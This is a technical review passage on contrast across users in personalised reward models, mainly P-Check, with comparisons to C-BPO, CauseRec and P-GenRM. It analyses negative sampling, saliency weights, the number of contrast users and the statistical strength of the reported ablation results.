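Research on contrastive learning in general gives a reason to avoid very dissimilar examples. In contrastive learning, a model learns embeddings by moving an example, called the anchor, closer to a matching example and away from negative ones. The anchor and its match might be two crops of one photograph, with other photographs as the negatives. The model already places an easy negative far from the anchor, so training on it changes the model little. Similarly, C-BPO's loss has a slope of only 0.05 for a text far below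 $\delta$, so such a text has little effect on training.

*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020) tested how much negatives of different difficulty contribute to a model of this kind. The easiest 95% or so were not enough to train the model well, and were unnecessary when the hardest 5% were present. But the very hardest negatives made the model worse, apparently because too many of them belonged to the same class as the anchor. The equivalent in a personalised reward model is a false negative, such as a response for another user when both users prefer terse responses.

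*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) describes the most useful negatives as those with a different label from the anchor that the model currently places close to it. Without labels, nobody can be sure which nearby examples differ from the anchor. The paper's method corrects for false negatives only approximately, and the remaining errors do more harm as the negatives get harder. The method therefore makes the hardness of the negatives adjustable.

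*Rethinking Samples Selection for Contrastive Learning* (2023) studied how similar negatives should be to the anchor by measuring gradients, which determine how far each example moves the model in training. The 25 negatives most similar to the anchor had the largest gradients on average, but their gradients also varied the most, which the paper takes as a sign of false negatives. Negatives about as similar to the anchor as its true match also had large gradients, with less variation. The paper recommends negatives that are neither too easy nor too hard.

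*LLM-CoT Enhanced Graph Neural Recommendation with Harmonized Group Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds this preference into a recommender system by training a network with reinforcement learning to pick negatives for each user. The network receives a reward of 1 for a negative that is fairly similar to the user but not too similar to the user's positive example. The reward is −1 if the negative is too similar to either the user or the positive example, and −0.5 if it is very dissimilar. Always taking the farthest candidates, as P-Check does within its chosen cluster, would tend to incur the −0.5 penalty.

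With these numbers, a false negative also counts as twice as bad as an easy negative, which favours choosing users who are too far away over users who are too close. But the numbers are Luo and colleagues' own judgement, not a finding. Adding the whole system to existing recommenders improved results by about 3 to 7% on data from Yelp and Amazon and by 0.5 to 1.2% on data from Steam, a video game platform. The system also uses item descriptions from a language model, so these gains do not show that penalising easy negatives helps.

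### Does answering the same query solve it?

P-Check partly addresses the problem of easy negatives. A photograph of a lorry is an easy negative for a photograph of a dog because almost everything about it differs. In P-Check, every contrast example answers the target user's query, so the reward model cannot distinguish it from the chosen response by subject alone. Even a response for a very different user may therefore be hard to tell apart from the chosen one.

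But length can be an obvious difference too, as it is between three lines and four paragraphs. Suppose the woman also prefers exact quantities, such as 50 ml of vinegar, to vague ones, such as a splash. If the response for the long-winded reader is long, chatty and vague, it differs from her choice in three respects, and the comparison cannot show which of them mattered to her. A terse reader who doesn't care about quantities would be a better contrast, because his response would differ from her choice only in its vagueness. His embedding might also be quite close to hers.

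The ideal contrast user is similar to the target user in most ways but differs in one that matters. Searching by overall distance cannot reliably find such a user, because a single distance doesn't show in how many ways two users differ.

P-Check is less exposed to easy negatives than C-BPO in another way, because its contrast examples only affect saliency. Suppose the negative pool has $n$ responses, and P-Check adds one that reaches the same fraction of the chosen response's score on every criterion. This fraction has the same effect on both ratios in the saliency formula, so it cancels out (ignoring the tiny constant in each denominator):

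$$\text{new saliency}(k) = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\text{old saliency}(k)$$

In P-Check, a contrast example that fails all the criteria equally has no effect, because every saliency shrinks by the same factor and rescaling restores the original weights. The same is true of an example that meets all the criteria as well as the chosen response does. An easy negative is therefore useless but not harmful.

The contrast examples that change the weights do well on some criteria and badly on others. Choosing a user who differs greatly from the target user should produce more of these examples if the response is good on the points everyone cares about. If the language model writes a strange response that fails nearly every criterion, choosing such a user doesn't help.

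### When the farthest users are outliers

Users at the far end of the scale may also be unusual in ways that have little to do with the target user. Suppose P-Check finds the same farthest cluster for Ana, Ben and the woman with the kettle. Users in this cluster always want a formal, legalistic tone, while the three target users prefer ordinary conversational English. If the target users' checklists include a criterion about tone, contrast with this cluster will raise that criterion's weight for all three. The weight then reflects a preference they share with almost everyone else, although the contrast was meant to show how they differ.

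*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* found that some negatives were consistently easy or consistently hard across different anchors. It also found that some easy negatives were similar in meaning to the anchor even though their embeddings pointed in roughly the opposite direction, so a large distance between embeddings does not guarantee a large difference in meaning.

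P-Check's fixed list of criteria prevents an outlier from adding a criterion about formal language, but it doesn't help if the list already contains such a criterion.

DPL avoids the extremes more directly because its contrast users are the central reviewers of several clusters, so they represent several kinds of taste. Choosing central users from several distant clusters would be a small change to P-Check and would probably reduce the influence of outliers.

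Another option is to change the contrast users during training. *Negative Sampling for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022), a review, notes that easy negatives help keep early training stable. It describes CuCo, a method that sorts the candidates and moves from easy ones to difficult ones. C-BPO could similarly start with distant users and move to closer ones, raising $\alpha$ as the overlap grows. This would not suit P-Check, which computes all its weights before training the checklist generator.

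*P-GenRM* trains its judge on a schedule of this kind, though its hard negatives are difficult cases rather than texts by other users. The last stage of training gradually increases their share. Without that stage, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 71.1% on Chatbot Arena-Personalized and from 65.3% to 63.8% on PRISM-Personalized. But the comparison removes the whole stage, so it does not show that the order of the examples mattered.

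### Why other methods look for similar users

Some methods look for users who resemble the target user as a source of positive examples, whereas dissimilar users can supply negative ones. If Ana's tastes are similar to Carla's but different from Ben's, a response that Carla liked is evidence of what Ana might like, and a response that suits Ben is evidence of what she might not like. Both uses work only if the distance measure reflects taste more than subject.

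*P-GenRM* uses similar users once the judge is trained. The system groups its written analyses of users' preferences into 50 clusters and represents each by a vector called a prototype. It then adjusts the prototypes so that they help predict the choices of the users assigned to them. To score a response for a new user, the system finds the nearest prototype and picks the $n$ most similar users. The judge scores the response $m$ times from the target user's own history and once from each similar user's history, and the system adds the two averages:

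$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j^{\text{similar}}$$

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the accuracies were:

| Scores used | Chatbot Arena-Personalized | PRISM-Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 own | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own and 8 similar | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 own and 16 similar | 72.6% | 64.6% |
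| 8 similar only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight scores based on similar users to sixteen based on the user's own history raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.4 on PRISM. Adding another sixteen scores based on the user's own history instead helped almost as much. The difference was less than half a point, within the standard errors of about 1.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM. The main advantage of using similar users is that the judge has to score each response 24 times instead of 32.

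Similar users were a poor substitute for the target user. Using them alone gave accuracy 5.8 points lower on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 points lower on PRISM than a single score from the target user's own history. With sixteen similar users instead of eight, the system did worse than with none. The formula gives their average the same weight however many there are, so the system probably got worse because the extra users were less similar to the target user.

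Zollo and colleagues used the simulated users of *PersonalLLM* to test whether data from similar users could make up for a new user's short history. Each of 1,000 new users had feedback on only five randomly chosen prompts, which might be unrelated to the user's new query. A database held the preferences of 10,000 other simulated users on 50 prompts each. For each new user, the system found the 20 most similar users in the database and searched their histories for three prompts like the new query. It then gave a language model the responses those users had liked best as examples to follow.

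The best version represented a user by subtracting the embedding of the losing response from that of the winning one for each prompt, then averaging the differences. As in DEP, the subtraction should remove much of the subject matter. This version did slightly better than using the new user's own five prompts, which suggests that someone else's opinion on a relevant question can be more useful than the user's own opinion on an irrelevant one.

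Zollo and colleagues also found that the language model wrote better responses when its prompt contained only responses the user had liked than when it contained both liked and disliked ones. This was an 8-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task, so stronger models may do better. A liked response from a similar user is easier for a model like this one to use, because it can imitate that response, whereas it has to work out what was wrong with a disliked one. P-Check and C-BPO do this during training.

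## How many contrast users are needed?

P-Check uses three contrast users for each query. Seo and Lee do not explain this choice or report results for any other number. In the appendix they cite for ablation studies of their settings, they vary only the numerical weights for the labels Essential, Important and Optional. They do test removing the contrast users altogether, which lowers accuracy by 1.7 to 3.3 points depending on the dataset. The margins of error on those figures are about two points, so a comparison of two contrast users with four might not have shown a clear difference.

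The saliency formula does show how the number affects the training data, even though it cannot show which number gives the best reward model.

### What an extra contrast user changes

With $K$ contrast users, the negative pool contains $K$ contrast examples and one response that the target user rejected. The rejected response is the only one in the pool that the target user has judged. P-Check averages the scores over the pool, so this response has a weight of $1/(K+1)$, which is 100% with no contrast users, 50% with one and 25% with three.

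The chosen response's scores stay the same whatever is in the pool, so saliency is a weighted average too:

$$\text{saliency}(k) = \frac{1}{K+1}\,s_{\text{rejected}}(k) + \frac{K}{K+1}\,\bar{s}_{\text{contrast}}(k)$$

Here $s_{\text{rejected}}(k)$ is the saliency that criterion $k$ would have if the rejected response were the whole pool, and $\bar{s}_{\text{contrast}}(k)$ is the average of the saliencies calculated separately for each contrast example. P-Check replaces negative values with zero only after combining all the terms.

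In the earlier invented example, the chosen response scored 9 on each of style, accuracy and completeness, the rejected response scored 5, 2 and 5, and the contrast example scored 2, 6 and 8. Suppose there are also a second contrast example with scores of 1, 7 and 8, and a third with 2, 8 and 7.

| Contrast users | Share of the rejected response | Saliency of style, accuracy, completeness | Weights |
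|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.056, 0.111, −0.056 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.065, 0.037, −0.102 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.123, −0.006, −0.117 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.144, −0.037, −0.106 | 1, 0, 0 |

Adding the first contrast user moves most of the weight from accuracy to style, and so from general quality to personal taste, which is the purpose of the method.

With the second contrast user, accuracy narrowly loses the rest of its weight. Yet the user may well have cared about accuracy, since she chose a response that scored 9 on it over one that scored 2. The rejected response still counts as evidence of this, but the contrast examples now outweigh it. A criterion that has positive saliency for the rejected response and negative saliency for the contrast examples loses all its weight once

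$$K \geq \frac{s_{\text{rejected}}(k)}{|\bar{s}_{\text{contrast}}(k)|}$$

For accuracy, this ratio is 0.111/0.086, or about 1.3, using the average of all three contrast examples. Accuracy therefore keeps some weight with one contrast user but not with two.

The checklist generator learns from many checklists, so one bad label would do little harm, but this error could be systematic. A capable language model usually writes an accurate response for any user, so contrast examples will tend to reduce the weight of accuracy in many checklists.

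The number of contrast users can change which response gets the higher reward. If a criterion's label depends on where it starts in the ranking, accuracy is Essential (weight 1.0) with no contrast users, Important (0.7) with one and Optional (0.3) with three. Suppose the judge gives scores of 9, 2 and 5 to an inaccurate response in the user's preferred style, and 5, 9 and 9 to an accurate one in a less suitable style. The accurate response wins by 14.0 to 11.9 with the labels from one contrast user, but loses by 11.1 to 10.4 with the labels from three.

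Seo and Lee's experiment with label weights gives some idea of how often this happens in practice. They kept the weight of Essential criteria at 1.0 and tried these combinations on PRISM:

| Weight of Important | Weight of Optional, with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7: 62.85%; 0.5: 61.10%; 0.3: 62.45% |
| 0.8 | 0.6: 63.22%; 0.4: 62.98%; 0.2: 63.75% |
| 0.7 | 0.5: 64.50%; 0.3: 65.11%; 0.1: 65.20% |
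| 0.6 | 0.4: 63.05%; 0.2: 62.60% |
| 0.5 | 0.3: 61.88% |

With three contrast users, demoting criteria to Optional doesn't seem to do much harm on PRISM-Personalized. If the demoted criteria often mattered to the user, giving Optional criteria more weight should raise the model's accuracy. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.5, with Important at 0.7, instead lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.20% to 64.50%. The dataset is a lenient test, though, because its filters removed many of the pairs in which one response is plainly bad, and a criterion about a response's accuracy matters most in those pairs.

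Adding contrast users changes both the variety of the contrast examples and their total weight. Seo and Lee could have separated these effects by keeping the rejected response's share at 50% however many contrast users they added. With three contrast users, the weights in the invented example would then be 0.86 for style and 0.14 for accuracy, so accuracy would keep some influence.

Extra contrast users also make the result less dependent on any one of them. If the judge's scoring errors are independent, the typical error in the average score of three contrast examples is about 58% of the error for one. A single false negative would make up a quarter of the pool with three contrast users, instead of half with one. But the average share of false negatives in the pool rises. If each contrast example has a 20% chance of being one, that share is 10% with one contrast user and 15% with three.

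Adding contrast users has less effect after the first few. The first cuts the rejected response's share from 100% to 50%, while the fourth cuts it from 25% to 20%. The generator learns only the labels, so another contrast user has no effect unless adding them changes a criterion's label. In the example, the third contrast user changes no labels.

Each extra contrast user adds a response that a language model must write and the judge must score. Seo and Lee point out that developers can do this work once, before training, and store the results. Using more contrast users in training does not slow down the finished reward model.

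### Going further down the ranking

P-Check takes the most distant candidates first, so as $K$ grows, the contrast users become less distant from the target user on average. The risk that each contrast example is a false negative then probably rises above the constant 20% assumed above. In a cluster of 50, P-Check selects the most distant 6% of users at $K = 3$ and the most distant half at $K = 25$. At $K = 50$ it selects everyone, so the query no longer affects which users are chosen.

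Some less distant users might still be useful if the farthest ones are outliers or produce contrasts that are too easy. But the contrast users all come from the same cluster, so their summaries are likely to be similar. If that cluster prefers formal, legalistic responses, ten contrast users may all provide much the same contrast.

The number of contrast users means something different in DPL, the method that compares reviews of the same item, because each contrast user represents a different cluster of reviewers. Qiu and colleagues use a few representatives because comparing the target user with everyone would be complex and inefficient. Increasing $K$ adds kinds of reviewer, but it also tends to make the clusters smaller, including the target user's own, from which DPL takes no contrast users. Some reviewers who would have been in that cluster can then fall into another and become contrast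 users, so a larger $K$ may bring in people more like the target user here too.

Averaging can weaken a contrast in other kinds of reward model. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) presents a method for scoring the individual steps of a solution and tests it with different numbers of incorrect answers as negatives. Using only the hardest one gave the highest accuracy in mathematics. The paper attributes this to larger numbers averaging in easier or noisier negatives. It still uses four by default, so that the result depends less on which negatives are sampled.

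That ranking adds negatives from hardest to easiest, whereas P-Check starts with the most distant user and adds closer ones, who should be harder to distinguish from the target user. A fourth contrast user might therefore improve the contrast in P-Check, even though a fourth incorrect answer weakens it under that ranking.

Using too few negatives can also limit training. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write user profiles and rewards it according to how well a judge ranks a list of candidates. The paper tested 4, 8 and 16 negatives from the same training batch, and 8 worked best in every comparison. Four random negatives rarely included one that was easy to confuse with the right candidate, so the ranking soon became nearly perfect, leaving little to improve. With 16, according to the paper, the list was too long for the judge to rank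 reliably.

Neither limit applies directly to P-Check, which selects its contrast users deliberately and has the judge score each response separately. Deliberate selection also made little difference in that experiment. Accuracy on one LaMP task was 79.8%, 80.1% and 79.9% with 2, 4 and 6 difficult negatives out of 8.

### More texts from other people

C-BPO, which trains a generator directly on people's texts, has no fixed number of contrast users. Ma, Zhao and colleagues instead varied the ratio of other people's texts to the target user's own. They used the 40 users with the longest histories so they could train on different fractions of each history. For each fraction, they compared ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

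More texts did not always help. A ratio of 1.5 gave worse results than a ratio of 1 when training used less than about half of a user's history, and better results only once it used enough of that history. Ma, Zhao and colleagues explain that the correction for preference overlap needs enough of the user's own texts to guide it. This fits the formula, which subtracts $\alpha$ times the average loss on those texts. That average is unreliable when there are only a few of them, and adding other people's texts does not help.

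Even the short histories in this experiment were long compared with those in chatbot data. These users had written more than most in datasets where histories were already long, so half a history probably still contained over a hundred texts.

Adding more texts by other people doesn't automatically increase their total weight in C-BPO, unlike adding contrast examples in P-Check, because C-BPO averages the loss on those texts and uses $\alpha$ to set the size of the correction. An unequal number of texts can still cause problems through the reference point $\delta$.

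Ideally, $\delta$ lies halfway between the average reward of the user's texts, $m^{+}$, and that of other people's texts, $m^{-}$. Ma, Zhao and colleagues say that BCO estimates it by averaging the rewards of all the texts in a training batch together. If there are $x$ texts by other people for each of the user's own, this gives

$$\delta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{m^{+} + x\,m^{-}}{1+x}$$

Suppose the average rewards are +1 for Ana's texts and −1 for everyone else's. The joint average is 0 when $x = 1$, as it should be. It is 0.33 when $x = 0.5$, −0.2 when $x = 1.5$, and −0.8 when $x = 9$.

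This shift changes how strongly training acts on each group. With $\delta$ at 0 and every text at its group's average, the loss has a slope of magnitude 0.27 for both groups. Leaving out the correction, with $\delta$ at −0.8 the magnitude is 0.14 for Ana's texts and 0.45 for the others. Training would then push other people's texts down about three times as strongly as it pushes hers up.

C-BPO avoids this by keeping a separate running average for each group. After each batch, it updates the two averages and takes their midpoint:

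$$m^{+} \leftarrow \lambda m^{+} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}^{+}, \qquad m^{-} \leftarrow \lambda m^{-} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{r}^{-}, \qquad \delta = \frac{m^{+}+m^{-}}{2}$$

Here $\bar{r}^{+}$ and $\bar{r}^{-}$ are the average rewards of the two groups in the latest batch, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the running averages change. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and Ana's running average is 1, a batch with only one of her texts, with a reward of 3, raises her average to 1.2. The number of other people's texts in the batch doesn't affect her average.

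Without the separate averages, performance fell noticeably when the ratio moved away from 1. With a ratio of 1.5 and little of the user's history, C-BPO did worse than fine-tuning on the user's own texts alone. It could still learn from other people's texts without the separate averages if it had enough of the user's history.

The experiment varies the number of texts, not the number of people. Three hundred texts could come from 300 people or from three, and with only three, the model might learn to avoid their quirks instead of learning what is unusual about the target user. Ma, Zhao and colleagues draw the texts at random from many users, so a larger sample will usually include more people. To measure the effect of the number of people, they would have to keep the number of texts fixed and vary how many people wrote them.

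### Negative users in a recommender system

An earlier experiment did vary the number of negative user representations, although they were artificial. In *CauseRec*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2021) trained a recommender system to predict which item a user would choose next, based on their earlier choices. The system treated the half of the user's history most similar to the next item as essential to their interests and the other half as dispensable.

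CauseRec makes a negative version of the user by replacing half of the essential items with items from a queue of recently processed histories. It makes a positive version by replacing half of the dispensable items instead. Training moves the real user's embedding closer to the positive versions and away from the negative ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested different numbers of each on reviews from Yelp and check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing app. Recall is the share of a user's later choices that appear among the system's top 50 recommendations. The hit rate is the share of users for whom at least one of those choices appears.

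| Negative versions | Positive versions | Yelp: recall | Yelp: hit rate | Gowalla: recall | Gowalla: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.541 | 0.219 | 0.559 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.116 | 0.558 | 0.224 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.113 | 0.542 | 0.210 | 0.541 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.106 | 0.524 | 0.204 | 0.521 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.096 | 0.483 | 0.185 | 0.498 |

Increasing the number of negative versions from one to eight helped a little when there was only one positive version. A measure that accounts for the order of the recommendations rose from 0.310 to 0.318 on Yelp but slipped from 0.413 to 0.412 on Gowalla. Increasing the number of positive versions to eight made the results worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the positive versions contain random items the user may not like, so extra ones add noise.

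The number of versions also changes the weight of the contrast in training. One of CauseRec's losses is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\{0,\; d(x,x^{+}_{m}) - d(x,x^{-}_{n}) + 1\}$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the real user, $x^{+}_{m}$ and $x^{-}_{n}$ are those of the $M$ positive and $N$ negative versions, and $d$ is Euclidean distance. Because this is a sum and not an average, it has one term with one version of each kind, 8 terms with eight negative versions and one positive, and 64 with eight of each. The weight of the whole loss stays the same, so the small gain from eight negatives could come from a stronger contrast instead of a more varied one. The weight cannot explain everything, however. Eight positive versions and one negative also give 8 terms, and that combination had the worst results in the table.

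CauseRec's negatives are also much more like the real user than P-Check's distant contrast users are, because they keep the less important half of the user's history and change only part of what matters most. A benefit from eight such negatives therefore does not imply that eight of the most distant users would help P-Check.

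## How much does contrast across users improve the reward model?

Seo and Lee trained P-Check on some of the users in PRISM-Personalized and tested it on unseen users from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and BESPOKE. For each pair of responses, the reward model had to predict which one the user preferred. Averaged over the three datasets and two judge sizes, P-Check was right 63.62% of the time, compared with 55.86% for the best of the other methods and 53.19% for the plain judge, which receives the user's history but no checklist.

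Seo and Lee report that P-Check improves on the plain judge by 19.61%, but this is a relative increase. Average accuracy rises from 53.19% to 63.62%, a gain of 10.4 percentage points. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the six accuracies behind P-Check's reported average have a mean of 63.42%.

With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the accuracies were:

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
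|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 52.80% | 53.56% | 55.46% |
| Judge with similar past choices | 54.17% | 58.15% | 57.75% |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe persona | 55.24% | 58.83% | 54.67% |
| Judge with a written rationale | 55.47% | 55.84% | 61.35% |
| Trained reward model with a SynthesizeMe persona | 62.74% | 56.42% | 50.47% |
| P-Check | 65.11% | 61.56% | 75.48% |

The rationale method is the closest comparison to P-Check because it was trained on the same kind of user summaries, queries and preference pairs. It generates a free-form explanation instead of P-Check's checklist.

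Much of P-Check's lead comes from BESPOKE, where it beat the next best method by 14 points, compared with less than 3 points on PRISM and Chatbot Arena. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the trained reward model was slightly better than P-Check on PRISM (61.39% against 60.91%).

For BESPOKE, annotators had scored each response from 1 to 5 on several aspects of personalisation, and Seo and Lee paired responses that had higher average scores with responses that had lower ones. The other two datasets exclude many clear-cut pairs, so BESPOKE may also contain more pairs with an obvious winner, which a judge can identify once it has the right criteria.

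P-Check also helped four other judges, including GPT-4o. On PRISM, it raised their accuracy from 55.1–59.8% to 63.2–64.8%. Using a better judge made little difference there once it had a checklist, so accuracy is probably limited by the checklists or by inconsistency in the users' own choices.

A reward model trained on all users' PRISM pairs, with no information about the user, would be a useful baseline, but it is missing. If the 63.3% in *P-GenRM* is for such a model and the two experiments are comparable, P-Check beats this baseline by about two points on PRISM, compared with 12 points over the plain judge.

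### How much comes from the contrast users?

Seo and Lee tested P-Check without contrast users, and also without saliency scoring. The contrast users act only through saliency, so removing saliency scoring removes their influence too. That makes it possible to arrange the results so that each row adds one component:

| Version | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 52.80% | 53.56% | 55.46% |
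| Checklist without saliency scoring | 59.98% | 58.46% | 66.68% |
| Saliency from the rejected response alone | 63.46% | 59.56% | 72.23% |
| Saliency with contrast users (full P-Check) | 65.11% | 61.56% | 75.48% |

The contrast users add 1.65 points on PRISM, 2.00 on Chatbot Arena and 3.25 on BESPOKE. The average is 2.3 points, about a sixth of the total gain over the plain judge. The checklist adds an average of 7.8 points, and saliency based on the rejected response adds 3.4. Even without the contrast users, P-Check beats every other method in the first table.

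It is not certain that the contrast users help at all. Each accuracy is an average over five runs with a 95% confidence interval, and the intervals with and without contrast users overlap on all three datasets. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. If two results are independent and have margins of error $m_1$ and $m_2$, the margin on their difference is

$$m_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

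On PRISM the margins are 2.44 and 2.56, so the drop is 1.65 ± 3.5 points. It is 2.00 ± 2.7 on Chatbot Arena and 3.25 ± 3.3 on BESPOKE. All three ranges include zero, though the BESPOKE range barely does. By the same calculation, the drop from removing saliency scoring is clear on PRISM (5.1 ± 3.1) and BESPOKE (8.8 ± 3.3).

The results drop on all three datasets, by an average of 2.3 ± 1.8 points. That would be fairly good evidence if the datasets were independent tests, but the checklist generator trains only on PRISM, and the same trained generator may have written the checklists for all three datasets. If so, a lucky training run would raise all three results. Seo and Lee do not say whether each of the five runs included new training or only repeated the scoring.

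The ablation table gives the full system margins of 2.44 on PRISM and 1.85 on Chatbot Arena, but the main results give 1.44 and 2.85 for the same accuracies. The margins differ by exactly one point on each dataset, which looks like a typing error in one of the tables. The drops from removing the contrast users are inconclusive on both datasets with either set of margins.

Even if the effect is real, it might not come from other people's tastes. Contrast users increase the negative pool from one response to four, and a larger pool makes saliency less sensitive to a stray point from the judge. Three responses written for nobody in particular might help just as much. The ablation doesn't test this, because it only compares training with contrast users to training without them. One could test it by having the same language models answer the query without any user summary, adding those answers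 to the pool, and training the generator again.

The weights for Essential, Important and Optional may also favour the full system slightly, because Seo and Lee tuned them on that system. A version without contrast users produces different labels and might do better with different weights.

### Generated text and short histories

Seo and Lee also used the reward models in two tests to improve a language model's responses to BESPOKE users. In the first, best-of-10 selection, the language model wrote ten responses to each query and the reward model picked one. In the second, the reward model labelled pairs of responses, and they used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries for this second test, using some of BESPOKE's real queries as examples.

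These are the results on BESPOKE's own score, which averages ratings for how well a response meets the user's need, its depth, its tone and its style:

| Reward model | Llama, best of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, best of 10 | Llama, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.55 | 51.69 | 51.55 |
| VPL | 52.19 | 53.36 | 53.55 |
| SynthesizeMe | 52.06 | 52.96 | 52.46 |
| Written rationale | 54.90 | 54.76 | 56.64 |
| P-Check | 59.76 | 57.32 | 61.21 |

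P-Check beat the rationale method by 2.6 to 4.9 points. It also scored higher on METEOR and on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. All these differences were statistically significant over five runs.

The best-of-10 comparison is a little uneven. The rationale and SynthesizeMe judges had to pick the best of ten responses at once, whereas P-Check scored each response separately, which is probably easier. But P-Check's lead was about as large with DPO, where the reward models only had to compare two responses. Thorough responses may also satisfy more criteria on any checklist, in which case some of the improvement would please most users.

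The checklists were also useful as instructions for the generator. First drafts improved more when the generator revised them with P-Check's checklist in its prompt than with a SynthesizeMe persona. Asking the generator to criticise its own draft often made the draft worse.

Selection among candidate texts seems to have plenty of room for improvement. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write many candidates for each task, then compared the choices of a general reward model with those of an oracle that picked the candidate closest to what the user had really written. The oracle's choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, while the reward model's levelled off almost at once.

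Part of that gap cannot be closed, because the oracle also benefits from chance overlaps in wording that no reward model could predict. Still, Ma, Zhang and Zhao recovered some of it with a tiny ranking network trained to predict how closely each candidate matched the user's text. Its weaker training examples were other attempts by the same generator at the same task. These are well-formed responses that this user would not have written, which is what P-Check's contrast examples are meant to be, but they require no contrast users.

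Personalisation is harder when users have short histories. Seo and Lee grouped the test users by history length and measured accuracy for each group, giving every user in a group equal weight. The other methods became less accurate as histories got shorter, while P-Check stayed relatively stable on both PRISM and Chatbot Arena. This may be because its generator has learned from other users what people tend to want from a given kind of query. With little history to go on, it can write a checklist that would suit most people, which will often predict the right response.

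The experiments on generated text and short histories all used the complete system. None were repeated without contrast users, so they provide no evidence about how much the contrasts contribute.

### Scoring a person with someone else's profile

A method can improve on all these tests without learning much about individuals. One control is to give the model a different user's information and measure how far its accuracy falls. If P-Check were right 65% of the time with a person's own summary and 64% with a stranger's, nearly all of its gain over the plain judge would come from checklists that suit people in general.

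This control would be easy to try with P-Check because it requires no retraining. Seo and Lee do not report it, but other researchers have run the same kind of test on other methods.

In Eldagla and colleagues' tests of Reward Basis Decomposition, replacing a user's reward direction with someone else's lowered accuracy by an average of 40 percentage points for simulated users, but hardly at all on PRISM and Community Alignment.

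They checked whether the method had suppressed a real difference. The result did not change when they removed the penalty that keeps the personal part of each user's weights small, or when they looked only at people with at least 200 preference pairs. When they learned this personal part for 60 new users in Community Alignment, accuracy fell by 1.2 points (± 1.3) with five pairs from each user and by 0.5 (± 0.3) with fifty.

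The shared direction alone was right 66.6% of the time for these new users, compared with 63.8% for the underlying general reward model. A reward model can therefore improve on unseen users just by learning preferences that people share, and this could explain part of P-Check's gains on unseen users. The null result does not necessarily apply to P-Check, though, because Reward Basis Decomposition gives each person one fixed direction, whereas P-Check writes new criteria for every query.

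He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, found a small but real personal effect. They recruited 32 trained annotators to compare chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. They then gave a language model one to eight of an annotator's past judgements and had it predict that annotator's judgement on a new pair. As a control, they gave it another annotator's judgements instead.

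| Examples given to the model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Another person's | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |

A person's own examples were better than another person's by 2.8 points for harmlessness ($p = 0.019$) and 4.4 for helpfulness ($p < 0.001$). Comparisons with the third row, which uses no examples, are approximate because it covers all the test items and the other two rows cover 84% of them. These comparisons suggest that another person's examples can be worse than none. If so, the 4.4-point gap for helpfulness comes partly from misleading examples, and a person's own examples improve on no examples by only about two points. It is therefore best to report all three conditions.

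Always predicting the label a person uses most often did about as well as the personalised model (1.9 points better for harmlessness, 4.2 points worse for helpfulness, neither difference significant). He and colleagues put more weight on the items where a person disagreed with the majority of annotators. On these items, the model gave the person's exact label 36 to 37% of the time, whereas predicting the majority label would always be wrong. But guessing at random among the three labels would be right 33% of the time, so this is weak evidence of individual taste.

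Asking people for their reasons helped more. The annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained each choice aloud. Adding these explanations to the examples raised accuracy by 1.6 points for harmlessness and 3.6 for helpfulness, which is about as much as contrast users add to P-Check. Explanations also address the same problem, since the woman with the kettle could say that the other response recommended bleach. However, collecting them took roughly five times as long per item as recording how people used the interface.

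*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports, in a related comparison, that a judge shown one evaluator's past scores matched that evaluator more closely than a judge shown a mix of several evaluators' scores. This also suggests real individual differences, at least among experts who rate business ideas.

### Caricatures of other users

The realism of P-Check's contrast examples depends on how well a language model can imagine another user. A user summary leaves out much of what is ordinary about the person, and a model writing from it may exaggerate what remains. For example, the model might write seven paragraphs of encouragement for a user who likes some warmth and detail, and he would find them tiresome.

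An exaggerated response like that is easy to tell apart from the target user's choice, and it will raise the weight of any criterion about length or tone. If the same style appears in the contrast examples for many target users, their checklists may mark its absence as Essential, even for people who had never thought about it. A model told that someone is religious or conservative may also write for a stereotype.

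Seo and Lee acknowledge that generated summaries and contrast responses can contain bias, which may affect the reward. They filter the summaries and checklists for quality. Using two different models to write the contrast responses helps less here, because both write from the same kind of summary and could exaggerate in the same way.

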